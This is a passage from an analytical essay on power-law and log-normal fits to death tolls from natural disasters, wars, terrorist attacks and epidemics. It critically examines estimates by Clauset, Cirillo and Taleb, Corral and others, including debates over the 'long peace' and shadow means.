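All five values are below 1, so the mean would be infinite if there were no upper limit. But the paper reports no goodness-of-fit test and no comparison with a log-normal. The standard error of 0.01 for wildfires can't be right, because it would require about 2,600 events above the threshold and the data contain only 146 wildfires. Those fires killed 3,665 people in total, so at most 73 of them can have killed 50 or more, and the standard error must be at least 0.06.

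The figure for all disasters combines very different events, including droughts, epidemics and transport accidents. Earthquakes and storms account for only about a tenth of its 38 million deaths. The way events are sorted into types is also debatable. According to *Incompleteness of natural disaster data and its implications* (2024), EM-DAT lists the Great Chinese Famine of 1958–61 among its floods and landslides.

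To examine how many disasters the database lacks, that paper draws a separate F-N curve for each decade. The curves since 1960 nearly coincide in the middle of the range. They bend at low death tolls, and the bend moves to smaller tolls in each later decade, as we would expect if reporting improved while the hazard stayed about the same. For the 1950s, EM-DAT lists roughly as many floods and landslides with 100 to 999 deaths as with 10 to 99. At the slope found for recent decades, there should have been about nine of the smaller disasters for every larger one.

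Joshi and colleagues (2024) had already applied this method to the database's earthquakes and found a power law that was stable over time. The later paper estimates that the record of earthquakes and other geophysical disasters with more than 1,000 deaths has been mostly complete since 1900. For disasters above the same death toll, the record of storms and other weather disasters probably became mostly complete in the 1930s, and the record of floods and landslides in the 1950s. Large earthquakes were harder to overlook because seismographs around the world recorded them.

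For 2000 to 2019, the paper gives α by maximum likelihood and estimates how many fatal disasters EM-DAT still leaves out.

| Type | α | Share of fatal disasters recorded | Missing deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes and other geophysical | 0.46 ± 0.04 | 92% | 4 |
| Storms and other meteorological | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 39% | 305 |
| Floods and landslides | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 16% | 1,465 |

The last two columns assume that each power law continues down to a single death. Two more detailed databases, one of earthquakes worldwide and one of American storms, support this assumption, since their curves are nearly straight down to that size. The missing small disasters therefore add little to the earthquake toll but about 19% to the toll from floods and landslides. At α = 0.96, floods with 10 to 99 deaths contribute almost as much to the total as floods with 1,000 to 9,999.

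The slopes for storms and floods have become steeper in recent decades because fewer of these disasters kill very large numbers of people. The paper attributes this to better warnings, evacuation and relief. People often have time to leave before a storm or flood but almost none before an earthquake, and the earthquake curve has changed little since 1960. The value of 0.65 for storms since 1900 is hard to apply to the present because the record combines decades with different slopes and lacks many of the smaller storms from the early decades.

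The inference about missing disasters is partly circular because it assumes that small disasters were as common relative to larger ones in 1960 as they are now. But the agreement between decades in the middle of the range does not depend on that assumption.

### Three disasters that outweighed the rest

Resources for the Future, which compiled the list of industrial accidents in the previous section, also listed 1,267 natural disasters from 1945 to 1986 that each killed at least 25 people. These disasters caused more than 2.3 million deaths, 66% of them in the ten worst. Three disasters killed more people than all the others combined: the 1948 earthquake in the Soviet Union (110,000 deaths), the 1970 cyclone in Bangladesh (500,000) and the 1976 earthquake at Tangshan in China (700,000). Without these three, the average annual death toll falls from 56,000 to about 25,000.

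Resources for the Future left out droughts, famines and epidemics, so the comparison covers only sudden disasters. It also depends on the death toll for Tangshan. If fewer than roughly 400,000 people died there, the three disasters killed fewer people than the rest combined. With China's official figure of about 242,000, those three of the 1,267 disasters still account for about 46% of the deaths.

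Uncertainty of this size is common. *Casualty totals*, a USGS page based on more than 40 years of earthquake alerts, reports that initial body counts are usually very low and the next estimates often much too high. Some governments also understate the toll for reasons of national security. USGS estimated that earthquakes killed an average of about 10,000 people a year between the early 1960s and 1995. That implies about 330,000 deaths, so the average can't include a toll of 700,000 at Tangshan. One earthquake can therefore make two organisations' yearly averages differ severalfold.

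The number of disasters with at least 25 deaths generally rose until the 1980s, but the number with at least 1,000 stayed roughly constant. Resources for the Future considered better reporting as an explanation for the rise, but thought it more likely that population growth and poverty had exposed more people to disasters. The later work on EM-DAT supports the reporting explanation. Better reporting would mainly add small disasters to the record, whereas greater exposure should have increased the number of large ones too, unless better protection cancelled the effect.

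### Is the earthquake curve steeper among the largest events?

*Earthquake Death Tolls* (Knopoff and Sornette, 1995) looked only at the largest earthquakes of the twentieth century and found α = 1.0 ± 0.3, which is higher than the other estimates for earthquakes. The estimates rise steadily with the size of the events they cover.

| Estimate | Earthquakes covered | α |
|---|---|---|
| Nishenko and Barton | Eight national records, about ten or more deaths | 0.25–0.46 |
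| *Incompleteness of natural disaster data and its implications* | Worldwide, 2000–2019, with other geophysical disasters | 0.46 |
| *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* | Worldwide, more than 1,000 deaths | 0.51 |
| Rodkin and Pisarenko | The 150 deadliest | 0.71 |
| Knopoff and Sornette | The very largest of the twentieth century | 1.0 |

Either a log-normal distribution or a power law with an upper limit would produce this pattern. The comparison is only suggestive, because the estimates come from different catalogues, periods and methods. The last estimate is also so uncertain that it is compatible with 0.71 and, if there is no upper limit, with either a finite or an infinite mean. Still, the comparison is a reason for caution about applying a slope estimated from earthquakes with hundreds of deaths to those with hundreds of thousands, which any forecast of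 the largest possible earthquake would have to do.

When Knopoff and Sornette divided each earthquake's death toll by the country's population, the distribution had a clear maximum. The raw tolls seem to have no limit partly because some of the deadliest earthquakes happened in countries with very large populations. They conclude that extending the power law gives only an upper bound on the risk, and that a better estimate would have to account for the link between death tolls and countries.

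Their admittedly speculative explanation for that link is that mountains raised by the same forces that cause earthquakes protected some ancient civilizations from invaders, and that these civilizations grew into today's most populous countries. Even if this explanation is wrong, a curve for the whole world will overstate the largest disaster possible in a small country if large death tolls require large populations.

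### A finite mean for European weather disasters

Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak (2025), in *Predicting hazards of climate extremes*, reach a different result from the EM-DAT fits. They analysed deaths from floods, storms and extreme temperatures in the 27 European Union countries between 1980 and 2023. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 67 daily records with more than about 418 deaths and found ξ = 0.46, or α = 2.2. A Bayesian fit gave an average ξ of 0.49, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.91. The whole interval is below 1, so the mean is finite even without an upper limit on deaths. The EM-DAT value for storms, α = 0.65, corresponds to ξ = 1.5, which is far outside this interval.

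Part of the difference is probably real. The European data contain no earthquakes and come mostly from rich countries with good warnings and medical care. The slopes for American floods and tornadoes are also steeper than −1. But heat caused the deadliest European events, and its toll is especially hard to measure. Sustainability by Numbers' *How many people died in disasters in 2024?* states a preference for leaving temperature deaths out of EM-DAT totals because the data are incomplete and inconsistent over time.

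The fit also depends on what counts as one event. Pacifici and colleagues put the death toll of the 2003 heatwave at nearly 75,000, but the largest value in their data is 20,089 deaths, recorded in Italy in July 2003. Their data list deaths by country and day, so one heatwave becomes several records. Combining them would replace several large values with one nearly four times the current maximum, making the tail heavier. The records also share the same weather, so 67 of them contain less information than 67 separate disasters would.

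The two studies also fitted different models. A pure power law has one slope everywhere above the threshold, but the slope of a generalized Pareto curve can change with N. At N deaths, with threshold u and scale β, it is

−N / (β + ξ(N − u))

For the European data, the Bayesian averages are β = 1,762 and ξ = 0.49, which give a slope of −0.5 at 1,000 deaths, −1 at about 3,000 and −1.8 at 20,000. If the data followed this curve exactly, the Hill estimator with a threshold of 418 would give α of about 0.62 in a large sample, almost the same as the EM-DAT value for storms. Fitting a pure power law would therefore have suggested an infinite mean for the European data too.

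It is unclear whether EM-DAT's storm record bends in the same way, because no test was reported with its fit. The finite mean for Europe depends mostly on the part of the curve above 3,000 deaths. Only about 20 of the 67 records are in that range, and some of them come from the same heatwaves. Pacifici and colleagues found no evidence that ξ had changed since 1980, although the frequency of extreme death tolls had changed.

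Even with a finite mean, their forecasts have wide intervals. For the end of 2029, they expect daily deaths to exceed about 18,000 on average once in the chosen return period, with a 95% predictive interval for that level of 6,369 to 82,583.

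## What do records of wars and terrorist attacks show?

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer of the statistical study of war, counted "deadly quarrels" that occurred between 1820 and 1945, from murders to world wars. American Scientist's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* argues for this approach on the grounds that every account of a war is biased, but some of the biases may cancel out in a large collection from many sources.

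Richardson claimed that the sizes of wars follow a power law and that wars begin at random at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) tested both claims on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths were consistent with a power law with α = 0.53 ± 0.07. The gaps between wars were consistent with a constant average rate of one new war every 1.91 years.

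### Similar lists, different exponents

Studies that use nearly the same list of wars can report different exponents. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* uses 119 wars between 1816 and 1980 from a list by Small and Singer and reports a density exponent of 1.80 ± 0.09, or α = 0.80. Clauset and colleagues, including Newman, used 115 wars and found 1.7 ± 0.2, or α = 0.7. The estimates are compatible, but the second has a larger standard error, probably because it allows for uncertainty about the threshold. With a fixed threshold and about 70 wars above it, the usual formula would give a standard error of only 0.08.

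An earlier study by Roberts and Turcotte is easy to confuse with Newman's. *War size distribution* (González-Val, 2015) reports that Roberts and Turcotte fitted power laws to 118 wars from Small and Singer's list and to 119 wars since 1500 from Levy's list, using several measures of intensity. An exponent for "119 wars" could therefore refer to Levy's list or to the one Newman used. To compare exponents, we would also need to know how each study measured the size of a war.

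| Study | Wars | Measure of size | Published exponent | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* | 119, 1816–1980 | Battle deaths per 10,000 people in the warring countries | Density, 1.80 | 0.80 |
| Clauset and colleagues | 115, nearly the same list | Same | Density, 1.7 | 0.7 |
| González-Val | 447, including civil and colonial wars | Battle deaths per 1,000 people in the warring countries | Density, 1.90 | 0.90 |
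| González-Val | Same | Battle deaths | Density, 1.74 | 0.74 |
| Clauset | 95 between states, 1823–2003 | Battle deaths | Density, 1.53 | 0.53 |
| Cirillo and Taleb | 565 conflicts, AD 1–2015 | Deaths of soldiers and civilians | Tail index, 1.50 | 0.67 |

Dividing deaths by the population of the warring countries makes the curve steeper because the largest wars usually involve the most people. In Clauset's data, the Second World War killed 16.6 million soldiers, about 2,400 times his threshold. It killed 106 in every 10,000 people in the warring countries, only 35 times the threshold in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. Relative to population, the worst war was between Paraguay and Bolivia in the 1930s, with 382 battle deaths per 10,000 people.

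Including civil wars also steepens the curve. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) compares the 95 wars between states with 264 civil wars from 1946 to 2008 and finds that the civil wars were smaller overall, with fewer very large ones. This may explain much of the gap between 0.53 and 0.74.

All six values of α are below 1, but a log-normal distribution is hard to exclude as an alternative to the power law. González-Val compared the two models for all 447 wars and could not favour either. He also fitted each year's conflicts from 1989 to 2010 separately. The power law failed the goodness-of-fit test in 8 of the 22 years, and in no year did it fit significantly better than the log-normal. (The samples for single years are small, with about 30 to 45 conflicts on average.)

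### Two thousand years of conflicts

Cirillo and Taleb extended the record back to the first century AD. Their 565 conflicts include civil wars and, for consistency with earlier work, the killings under Stalin and Mao. Older conflicts are much less likely to appear in the record. The list has 504 conflicts since 1500, about one a year, and only 61 from the fifteen centuries before, about one every 25 years.

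A generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths has ξ = 1.50 ± 0.12, or α of about 0.67. The estimate is about four standard errors above 1, the value at which the mean becomes infinite. Using only conflicts since 1500 gives ξ = 1.41, so doubtful ancient death tolls can't be the only reason for the heavy tail.

To build in an upper limit, they first multiplied each death toll by the growth in world population since the conflict, which expresses it on the scale of the 7.2 billion people alive in 2015. Then they applied the transformation

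Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

where Y is the rescaled death toll, L is the threshold of 145,000 deaths and H is the limit of 7.2 billion. The transformation hardly changes most death tolls but stretches those close to the limit. A conflict with 228 million deaths becomes 232 million, one with 3.6 billion becomes 5 billion, and one that kills everyone becomes infinite. Since Z has no upper limit, they could fit an ordinary generalized Pareto distribution to it, which gave ξ = 1.59, and then convert the fitted distribution back to deaths.

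The mean of the converted distribution is the shadow mean. If β is the fitted scale and b = αβ/H, the formula is

shadow mean = L + (H − L) × e^b × b^α × Γ(1 − α, b)

where Γ is the incomplete gamma function, a standard function in statistical software. The shadow mean of 36.9 million deaths that Cirillo and Taleb report is 2.08 times the average of the recorded conflicts above the threshold, 17.7 million.

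The published parameters do not quite reproduce this result. With ξ = 1.5915 and β = 496,668, the formula gives about 30.5 million, or 1.7 times the sample average. The mean also depends on how the calculation applies the limit. The next table uses the same parameters to compare the transformation with the two simpler assumptions from the second section.

| Treatment of the limit | Mean deaths per conflict | Ratio to the sample average |
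|---|---|---|
| No events beyond the limit | 21 million | 1.2 |
| Transformation | 31 million | 1.7 |
| Excess placed at the limit | 34 million | 1.9 |

All three means are higher than the sample average, but the difference could be as small as a fifth. The recorded conflicts can't show which treatment is right, because none of them killed more than 19% of the world's population. The shadow mean is mostly an extrapolation, since about 60% of it comes, under the transformed distribution, from conflicts that would kill a larger share than that.

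When Cirillo and Taleb raised the threshold from 50,000 to 145,000 deaths, the sample average rose by 39% but the shadow mean rose by only 0.3%. Both should have risen by nearly the same factor, because almost all the deaths occur in the largest conflicts and raising the threshold leaves out only smaller ones. The fits at different thresholds therefore can't all describe the same tail, and the ratio of 2.88 at the lowest threshold is probably less reliable than it looks.

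### What resampling can't repair

Estimates of old death tolls can differ widely. Those for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 to 36 million. Historians long based them on a fall in the population recorded by tax censuses, but some of that fall may have happened because the rebellion left fewer officials to count people. Cirillo and Taleb say that the usual figure of 13 million could be ten times too high.

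They tested whether such errors affect ξ by drawing each death toll at random between its lowest and highest estimates, which hardly changed the result. They also created 100,000 samples by removing up to 10% of the conflicts above the threshold, and ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of them. It fell below 1 only when most of the removed conflicts were among the largest, such as the world wars. They created another 100,000 samples by drawing conflicts from the list with replacement, so some appeared several times and others not at all. Fewer than 0.5% of these samples gave a ξ of 1 or less.

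The tests show that ξ does not depend on any one death toll, but they treat errors and omissions as random. If chroniclers generally exaggerated the largest massacres more than the smaller ones, drawing each toll separately would not reveal it, because the high and low errors would mostly cancel out. Deleting conflicts at random also can't account for categories of conflict that never entered the record, such as wars in the Americas before Europeans arrived.

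Resampling can't settle what counts as one conflict either, because Cirillo and Taleb's random samples keep historians' groupings. The name "Mongol invasions" covers many campaigns over more than a century, and the Hundred Years' War is a similar label. Such groupings are more common for ancient and medieval wars, so they can make the past look more violent. Cirillo and Taleb considered dividing any conflict longer than 25 years but found no good reason to prefer 25 years to 17.

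Resampling also cannot produce a conflict larger than those on the list, so it can show how much ξ varies among similar records but not whether the power law continues beyond the largest conflict. Corral's log-normal simulations for epidemics are more useful for that question because they start from a different distribution.

### Has war declined?

The historian John Lewis Gaddis used the term "long peace" for the decades after 1945, when the great powers did not fight each other directly. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined over a much longer period. According to Cirillo and Taleb, Pinker divided death tolls by world population to show the relative impact of each conflict. The table shows four conflicts from their data rescaled in this way.

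| Conflict | Estimated deaths | Share of world population | Equivalent for 7.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms, China, third century | 38 million | 18.8% | 1.35 billion |
| An Lushan rebellion, eighth century | 13 million | 5.4% | 389 million |
| First World War | 15 million | 0.9% | 63 million |
| Second World War | 73 million | 3.2% | 228 million |

The Second World War killed the most people in absolute terms, but it ranks third of the four after rescaling. Rescaling also multiplies any error in an ancient toll. If the An Lushan rebellion killed 1.3 million people, its rescaled toll would be 39 million, less than that of the First World War.

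Clauset objects that dividing war deaths by world population assumes that each additional person adds equally to the violence, wherever they live. On that assumption, doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. He says there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. He adds that population has risen so much in two centuries that dividing by it almost always produces a decline.

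These are good reasons not to use rescaled tolls to judge whether the process that causes wars has changed, but rescaling is still useful for measuring an individual's risk. If annual war deaths stay the same while the population triples, the average person's risk of dying in a war each year falls to a third of what it was. Pinker could be right that this risk has fallen even if the frequency and absolute size of wars have not changed.

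Cirillo and Taleb argue that the decades since 1945 are too short a period to show a decline. In their data, conflicts with more than five million deaths began 93 years apart on average. At a constant rate, the chance of none in 60 years would be about 52%. With rescaled death tolls, the average gap is 35 years and the chance falls to 18%.

However, the average gap covers two thousand years, and the rate may have changed during that time. The world had about 200 million people in the third century, so a war had to kill one person in 40 to reach five million deaths. If the rate were constant, the gaps should differ from their average by about 74% of that average. The actual figure is 122%, so the largest conflicts were more clustered than expected, although there are only about 20 gaps in the record.

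They also tested whether conflicts above the 25,000-death threshold have occurred at a constant rate since 1500, and found no significant departure from one. This test uses many more events, but most are far smaller than the world wars. They say in the abstract that their results are inconsistent with the claim of a long peace. They later write that the data are neither for nor against a structural change, a weaker conclusion that fits the evidence better.

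### How long would the peace have to last?

In an analysis first published in 2018, Clauset asked how unusual the long peace would be if nothing had changed. He defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, and a quarter of the wars in his list were that large.

| Period | Large wars | Years per large war |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10.1 |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 |

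He kept the dates of the 95 wars and gave each a size drawn at random from the historical sizes. Of these simulated histories, 62% had a period of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, and about 11% had a period as violent as 1914 to 1939. The post-war period was only slightly more peaceful than the century before 1914.

This test is for such a peaceful period anywhere in the record, but we can also test the years since 1940 alone. If the 24 large wars were scattered at random over the 181 years, there would be about a 10% chance of five or fewer in the last 64. This is stronger evidence for a decline than the 62%, but it is still weak. The 10% figure also overstates the evidence, because researchers began asking about a long peace only after noticing that a quieter period had followed the two world wars.

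The risk of large wars may have changed even if statistical tests don't detect a change. Large wars were about half as frequent from 1940 to 2003 as from 1823 to 1939, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.14 to 1.3, so the true rate could have fallen by about 86% or risen by about 30%. Clauset likewise says that his results can't rule out a change, although he thinks a dramatic one is unlikely.

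He then extended the simulations into the future. If large wars continued at the post-war rate of one every 12.8 years, the peace would have to last another hundred years after 2003 before it became statistically significant. Even with no large wars, it would take only a few decades less. The war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has passed his threshold for a large war. From 2004 to 2026, we would expect about two large wars at the post-war rate and three at the long-run rate, so the period is too short to tell the two rates apart.

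Clauset estimates a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. A simple count gives nearly the same figure, since one such war in 181 years implies a 42% chance per century. The fitted power law gives about one such war every 220 years on average. Changing the exponent α by one standard error in either direction moves that interval to about 130 or 380 years.

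He calls it a mystery that the record fits a constant process even though population, technology and the number of countries have changed so much. One possible explanation is that regional changes cancelled each other out, as wars between European powers became rarer and wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia became more common. If so, a single global curve would not show the declines in some regions and the increases in others.

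### The case for a change point

Cunen, Hjort and Nygård reach a different conclusion from data on the same 95 wars. They look for a change point, a date that divides the record into two periods with different distributions of battle deaths. Using the whole distribution instead of only the largest wars, they find that the most likely change point is around 1950, after which wars were less deadly.

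Using all the wars gives the test more power, since the record has only 24 large ones. But the result could come from a drop in medium-sized wars, which would be weak evidence about the risk of another world war. Searching many possible dates also makes an apparent change more likely to turn up by chance, so the calculation has to allow for that.

*Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) tries to date the change more precisely by combining the battle deaths with the yearly frequency of the word "anti-war" in books, on the theory that wars became less deadly because attitudes changed. The calculation assumes that both series changed at the same time, which the paper calls a strong assumption, and combining them makes the date more precise only if that is true. Attitudes could change years before wars do, and a deadly war could make people write "anti-war" more often.

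*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* finds only a weak correlation between a war's duration and its death toll, so the deadliest wars are not simply the longest. To tell whether the tail has changed, researchers may therefore need to study how quickly wars escalate as well as how often they begin. González-Val found that deaths tended to grow more slowly in conflicts that had already killed more people. If that pattern also holds for the largest wars, it would eventually bend the F-N curve downwards.

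### Terrorist attacks

The curve for terrorist attacks is steeper. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, analysed a database of more than 28,000 attacks between 1968 and June 2006, of which 9,101 killed someone. For the 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths, they found a density exponent of 2.38 ± 0.06, so α is about 1.4. The power law passed their goodness-of-fit test, and they rejected a log-normal distribution.

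The deadliest entry is the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, with 2,749 deaths. Clauset and colleagues argue that it belongs to the same distribution as smaller attacks, although many people regard it as an outlier. Their fitted curve predicts 0.3 attacks of that size or larger during the period covered, or about a one in four chance of at least one, so the attack is no reason to reject the curve.

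With α = 1.38, the mean is finite even without an upper limit. Attacks above the threshold of 12 deaths would kill about 44 people on average, and attacks deadlier than the one on New York would contribute 13% of that mean. Only about 1% would come from attacks with more than a million deaths, so raising the limit from a million to a billion would barely change the mean. For wars, with α = 0.53, raising a distant upper limit tenfold roughly triples expected deaths.

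The finite mean is less certain than the small standard error suggests, because the exponent changed over time. When Clauset and colleagues fitted two-year periods separately, the density exponent was about 2 until 1998 and about 2.5 afterwards, so α rose from roughly 1 to 1.5. This rise may reflect a change in record-keeping rather than in terrorism. The database covered mostly international attacks until about the same time, when it began to include many more domestic ones, and the earlier coverage may have made large attacks look relatively more common.

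The slope also varies with the place and the weapon. These estimates count injuries as well as deaths.

| Attacks | Number in the record | α |
|---|---|---|
| OECD countries | 1,244 | 1.02 ± 0.09 |
| Other countries | 9,634 | 1.51 ± 0.07 |
| Explosives | 4,869 | 1.52 ± 0.07 |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 1.37 ± 0.05 |
| Chemical or biological weapons | 19 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

For attacks in OECD countries, the estimated slope is too close to 1 to show whether the mean would be finite without a limit on the size of attacks. The estimate for chemical and biological weapons is much lower, but it comes from only 19 attacks, and Clauset and colleagues say the casualty figure for the largest, the sarin attack in Tokyo, is too high. If the low slope were correct and continued beyond the data, these weapons would eventually account for most of the largest attacks despite being rare in the record, but there are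 too few attacks to support that forecast.

### Why attacks might follow a power law

Clauset and colleagues propose that the power law comes from a competition between terrorists and governments. In a simplified version of their model, the potential size of an attack grows exponentially with planning time, at a rate g. But longer plans are more likely to fail, because the police may arrest the planners or the group may give up. The chance that a plan survives for time t is e^(−ht), where h is the failure rate.

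An attack with at least N casualties then needs a planning time of (ln N)/g. The chance that a plan survives that long is

e^(−h (ln N)/g) = N^(−h/g)

so α is h/g. If the two sides are evenly matched, α is 1. A government with a slight advantage pushes it a little above 1, and the observed value of 1.38 would mean that the failure rate is 38% higher than the growth rate. The model shows how a power law could arise, but the evidence for its two exponential rates is mostly anecdotal. The planning for September 2001 apparently began in 1996, while the bombers who tried to copy the London attacks of July 2005 two weeks later had little time to prepare, and none of their main charges exploded.

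*A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) describes a rival explanation, in which terrorist cells merge and break up until their sizes follow a power law. The model assumes that the severity of attacks follows the same pattern. Researchers who developed an earlier version for insurgencies suggested that every conflict of this kind approaches a density exponent of 2.5, or α = 1.5. Clauset and colleagues doubt that one value applies everywhere, because their own estimates vary widely across weapons and countries.

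They also checked whether attacks are deadlier in larger cities, since city populations follow a power law too, but found only a very weak correlation. A statistical model designed to predict how often countries suffer attacks did no better at predicting severity. Its highest prediction was fewer than ten deaths in one attack.

### Comparing attacks with wars

Clauset and colleagues compared their density exponent of 2.38 for terrorism with the 1.80 for war from *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. The terrorism exponent describes deaths, while the war exponent describes deaths relative to population. Using Clauset's later estimate of 1.53 for battle deaths makes the difference larger, with α at 1.38 for terrorism and 0.53 for war.

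But part of the contrast comes from how an event is defined in each record. The terrorism database lists each attack on one target in one city on one day separately, so the attacks of September 2001 appear as three entries. A single entry in a list of wars can cover several years of fighting on different continents. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) examined individual clashes within wars and found density exponents spread around 2.5, compared with 1.5 to 1.7 for whole wars. The corresponding values of α are near 1.5 for clashes, which is close to the value for terrorist attacks, and between 0.5 and 0.7 for wars.

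Deaths per clash can have a finite mean even if deaths per war do not, because some wars contain vastly more clashes than others. If each clash kills 20 people on average, a war with 100 clashes will kill roughly 2,000 people and a war with a million clashes roughly 20 million. The heavy tail for whole wars would then come mainly from variation in the number of clashes per war. Similarly, counting each terrorist campaign as one event might give a flatter curve than counting each attack separately.

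## What do records of epidemics show?

An epidemic can grow much as a war does, with each case leading to more cases. The worst epidemics have killed a larger share of humanity than any recorded war. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) applied the method from their study of wars to 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median death toll is 76,000, but the average is 4.9 million. The Black Death killed about 137.5 million people, 39% of the total. Together with the sixth-century Plague of Justinian and the influenza of 1918, it caused 74% of the deaths.

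Cirillo and Taleb found that the F-N curve looks roughly straight, the maximum-to-sum ratio does not converge to zero, and the Hill estimates of ξ are above 1. They then applied the upper-limit transformation from their war study and fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 25 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths. They estimated ξ = 1.62 (α of about 0.62), so the mean would be infinite if the population had no limit.

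The standard error of ξ is 0.52, so the estimate is only 1.2 standard errors above 1, compared with about four for wars. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data could show that the mean is finite, but they would still expect the variance to be infinite, which would make sample averages unreliable.

They also created 10,000 copies of the record in which each death toll varied by up to 20%, and ξ stayed above 1 in all of them. But historians' estimates differ by much more than 20%. The paper's table gives 17 to 100 million deaths for the 1918 influenza and 25 to 100 million for the Plague of Justinian. Many of the other tolls are plainly rough guesses, since five epidemics have exactly 100,000 deaths and four have exactly one million.

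### The shadow mean for epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb report a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, about 1.5 times the sample average of 13.9 million. This shadow mean seems too low for their own fit. Their formula gives 20.1 million only with a scale parameter that they had reduced to describe the tail as a share of all 72 epidemics. With the scale for the 25 epidemics above the threshold (β = 1.17 million), the formula gives about 57 million, four times the sample average.

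Nearly 90% of those 57 million expected deaths come from epidemics deadlier than the Black Death. The larger figure is therefore mostly extrapolation and should not replace the published one as a forecast. It shows how much a fitted tail can add to an average when the record contains only 25 large events.

### What Cirillo and Taleb concluded for policy

In April 2020, Cirillo and Taleb argued that governments should not compare deaths in a pandemic with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders. The number of people who die in falls hardly changes from year to year, whereas deaths in an epidemic can multiply. This argument holds for any distribution in which next year's toll could be thousands of times this year's, even if its mean is finite.

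They also argued against basing precautions on the average forecast of a compartmental model, which divides a population into groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered people and calculates how they move between groups. Small errors in the inputs compound, so the average can be reassuring even when a disaster is possible. They recommended planning for extremes, as Dutch engineers did when they used extreme value theory to decide how high to build dykes. That is reasonable advice for deciding how much to prepare. But a government also needs to know how many deaths a particular measure would prevent. Compartmental models can at least estimate this, while an F-N curve contains no information about it.

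### A log-normal passes the same tests

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, objected that the 72 epidemics do not establish a power law. He later expanded the comment into the paper on epidemic tails. He simulated records from a log-normal distribution fitted to all 72 death tolls, and they matched the real record on every test that Cirillo and Taleb had used, including the maximum-to-sum ratio.

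One of those tests is the mean-excess plot, which shows the average amount by which events exceed a threshold as the threshold rises. For a power law with a finite mean, the plot is a rising straight line. Cirillo and Taleb found a rising line and took it as evidence of a power law. Corral points out that if α is below 1, the average excess is infinite at every threshold, so a plot calculated from data cannot estimate it. His log-normal records produced similar rising plots.

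Corral added a sharper test, based on the logarithms of the death tolls. Under a power law, ln(x/u) follows an exponential distribution, so the ratio of its standard deviation to its mean is 1. Under a log-normal, the ratio is lower. For the 21 largest epidemics, the ratio was close enough to 1 that he could not reject the power law. When he included smaller epidemics, the log-normal fitted significantly better. But the largest events in log-normal records also look like they follow a power law, so the result for the top 21 does not favour either model.

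The log-normal also predicts the drift in α. Corral's formula gives nearly the same values of α as the data when it uses his fitted parameters, which are a median of about 34,000 deaths (before he cuts the distribution off at 1,000) and a standard deviation of 1.6 orders of magnitude.

| Threshold (deaths) | Epidemics above it | α estimated from the record | α expected from the log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
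| 33,000 | 43 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 360,000 | 21 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

Corral also notes that α exceeds 1 at the highest thresholds, which he says seems to contradict the claim of an extremely heavy tail. This evidence is weak because the estimate in Cirillo and Taleb's table passes 1 only when five or fewer epidemics remain, and its standard error is then nearly 0.5. Even the log-normal would predict an α of only about 0.8 at 100 million deaths.

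Changing the record made little difference to the estimates.

| Record | Epidemics | Epidemics above the threshold | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 429 BC to 2020 | 72 | 43 | 0.34 |
| 1485 to 2000 | 50 | 38 | 0.33 |
| 429 BC to 2020, as a share of world population | 72 | 42 | 0.35 |

The second record leaves out the Black Death, so the low α does not depend on that one event. It also does not depend on the early figure for COVID-19. Cirillo and Taleb entered 133,500 deaths while the pandemic was still spreading, and the World Health Organization later estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone. Using that estimate would lower α only from 0.34 to 0.33.

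Cirillo and Taleb do not seem to have published a direct reply to Corral. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* restates their result and describes the exponent as "patently lower than 1". Corral shows that the upper-limit transformation changes the largest death toll only from 137.5 to 138.7 million. A fit to the transformed data is therefore practically the same as a fit to the original, so the transformation does not answer the objection.

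### Gaps in the list

The list contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but 11 that began after 2007. Corral attributes this mostly to missing records, since epidemics are unlikely to have become that much more common. Small epidemics are missing most often. Only two of the 17 with fewer than 10,000 deaths are in the older half of the list, which runs to 1813.

Cirillo and Taleb tried to allow for missing epidemics by removing up to seven at random and refitting the tail, and ξ again stayed above 1. Corral points out that this can't make up for events that were never recorded, a problem that also affects the list of wars.

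In Spain alone, he found ten epidemics between 1283 and 1800 that killed more than 10,000 people and are not on the list. Two of them fall in the long medieval gap. If historians found 40 more epidemics with about 50,000 deaths each, α above the 33,000 threshold would rise from 0.34 to 0.59. The mean would still be infinite without an upper limit, but an epidemic ten times as deadly would be about four times as rare, rather than twice as rare.

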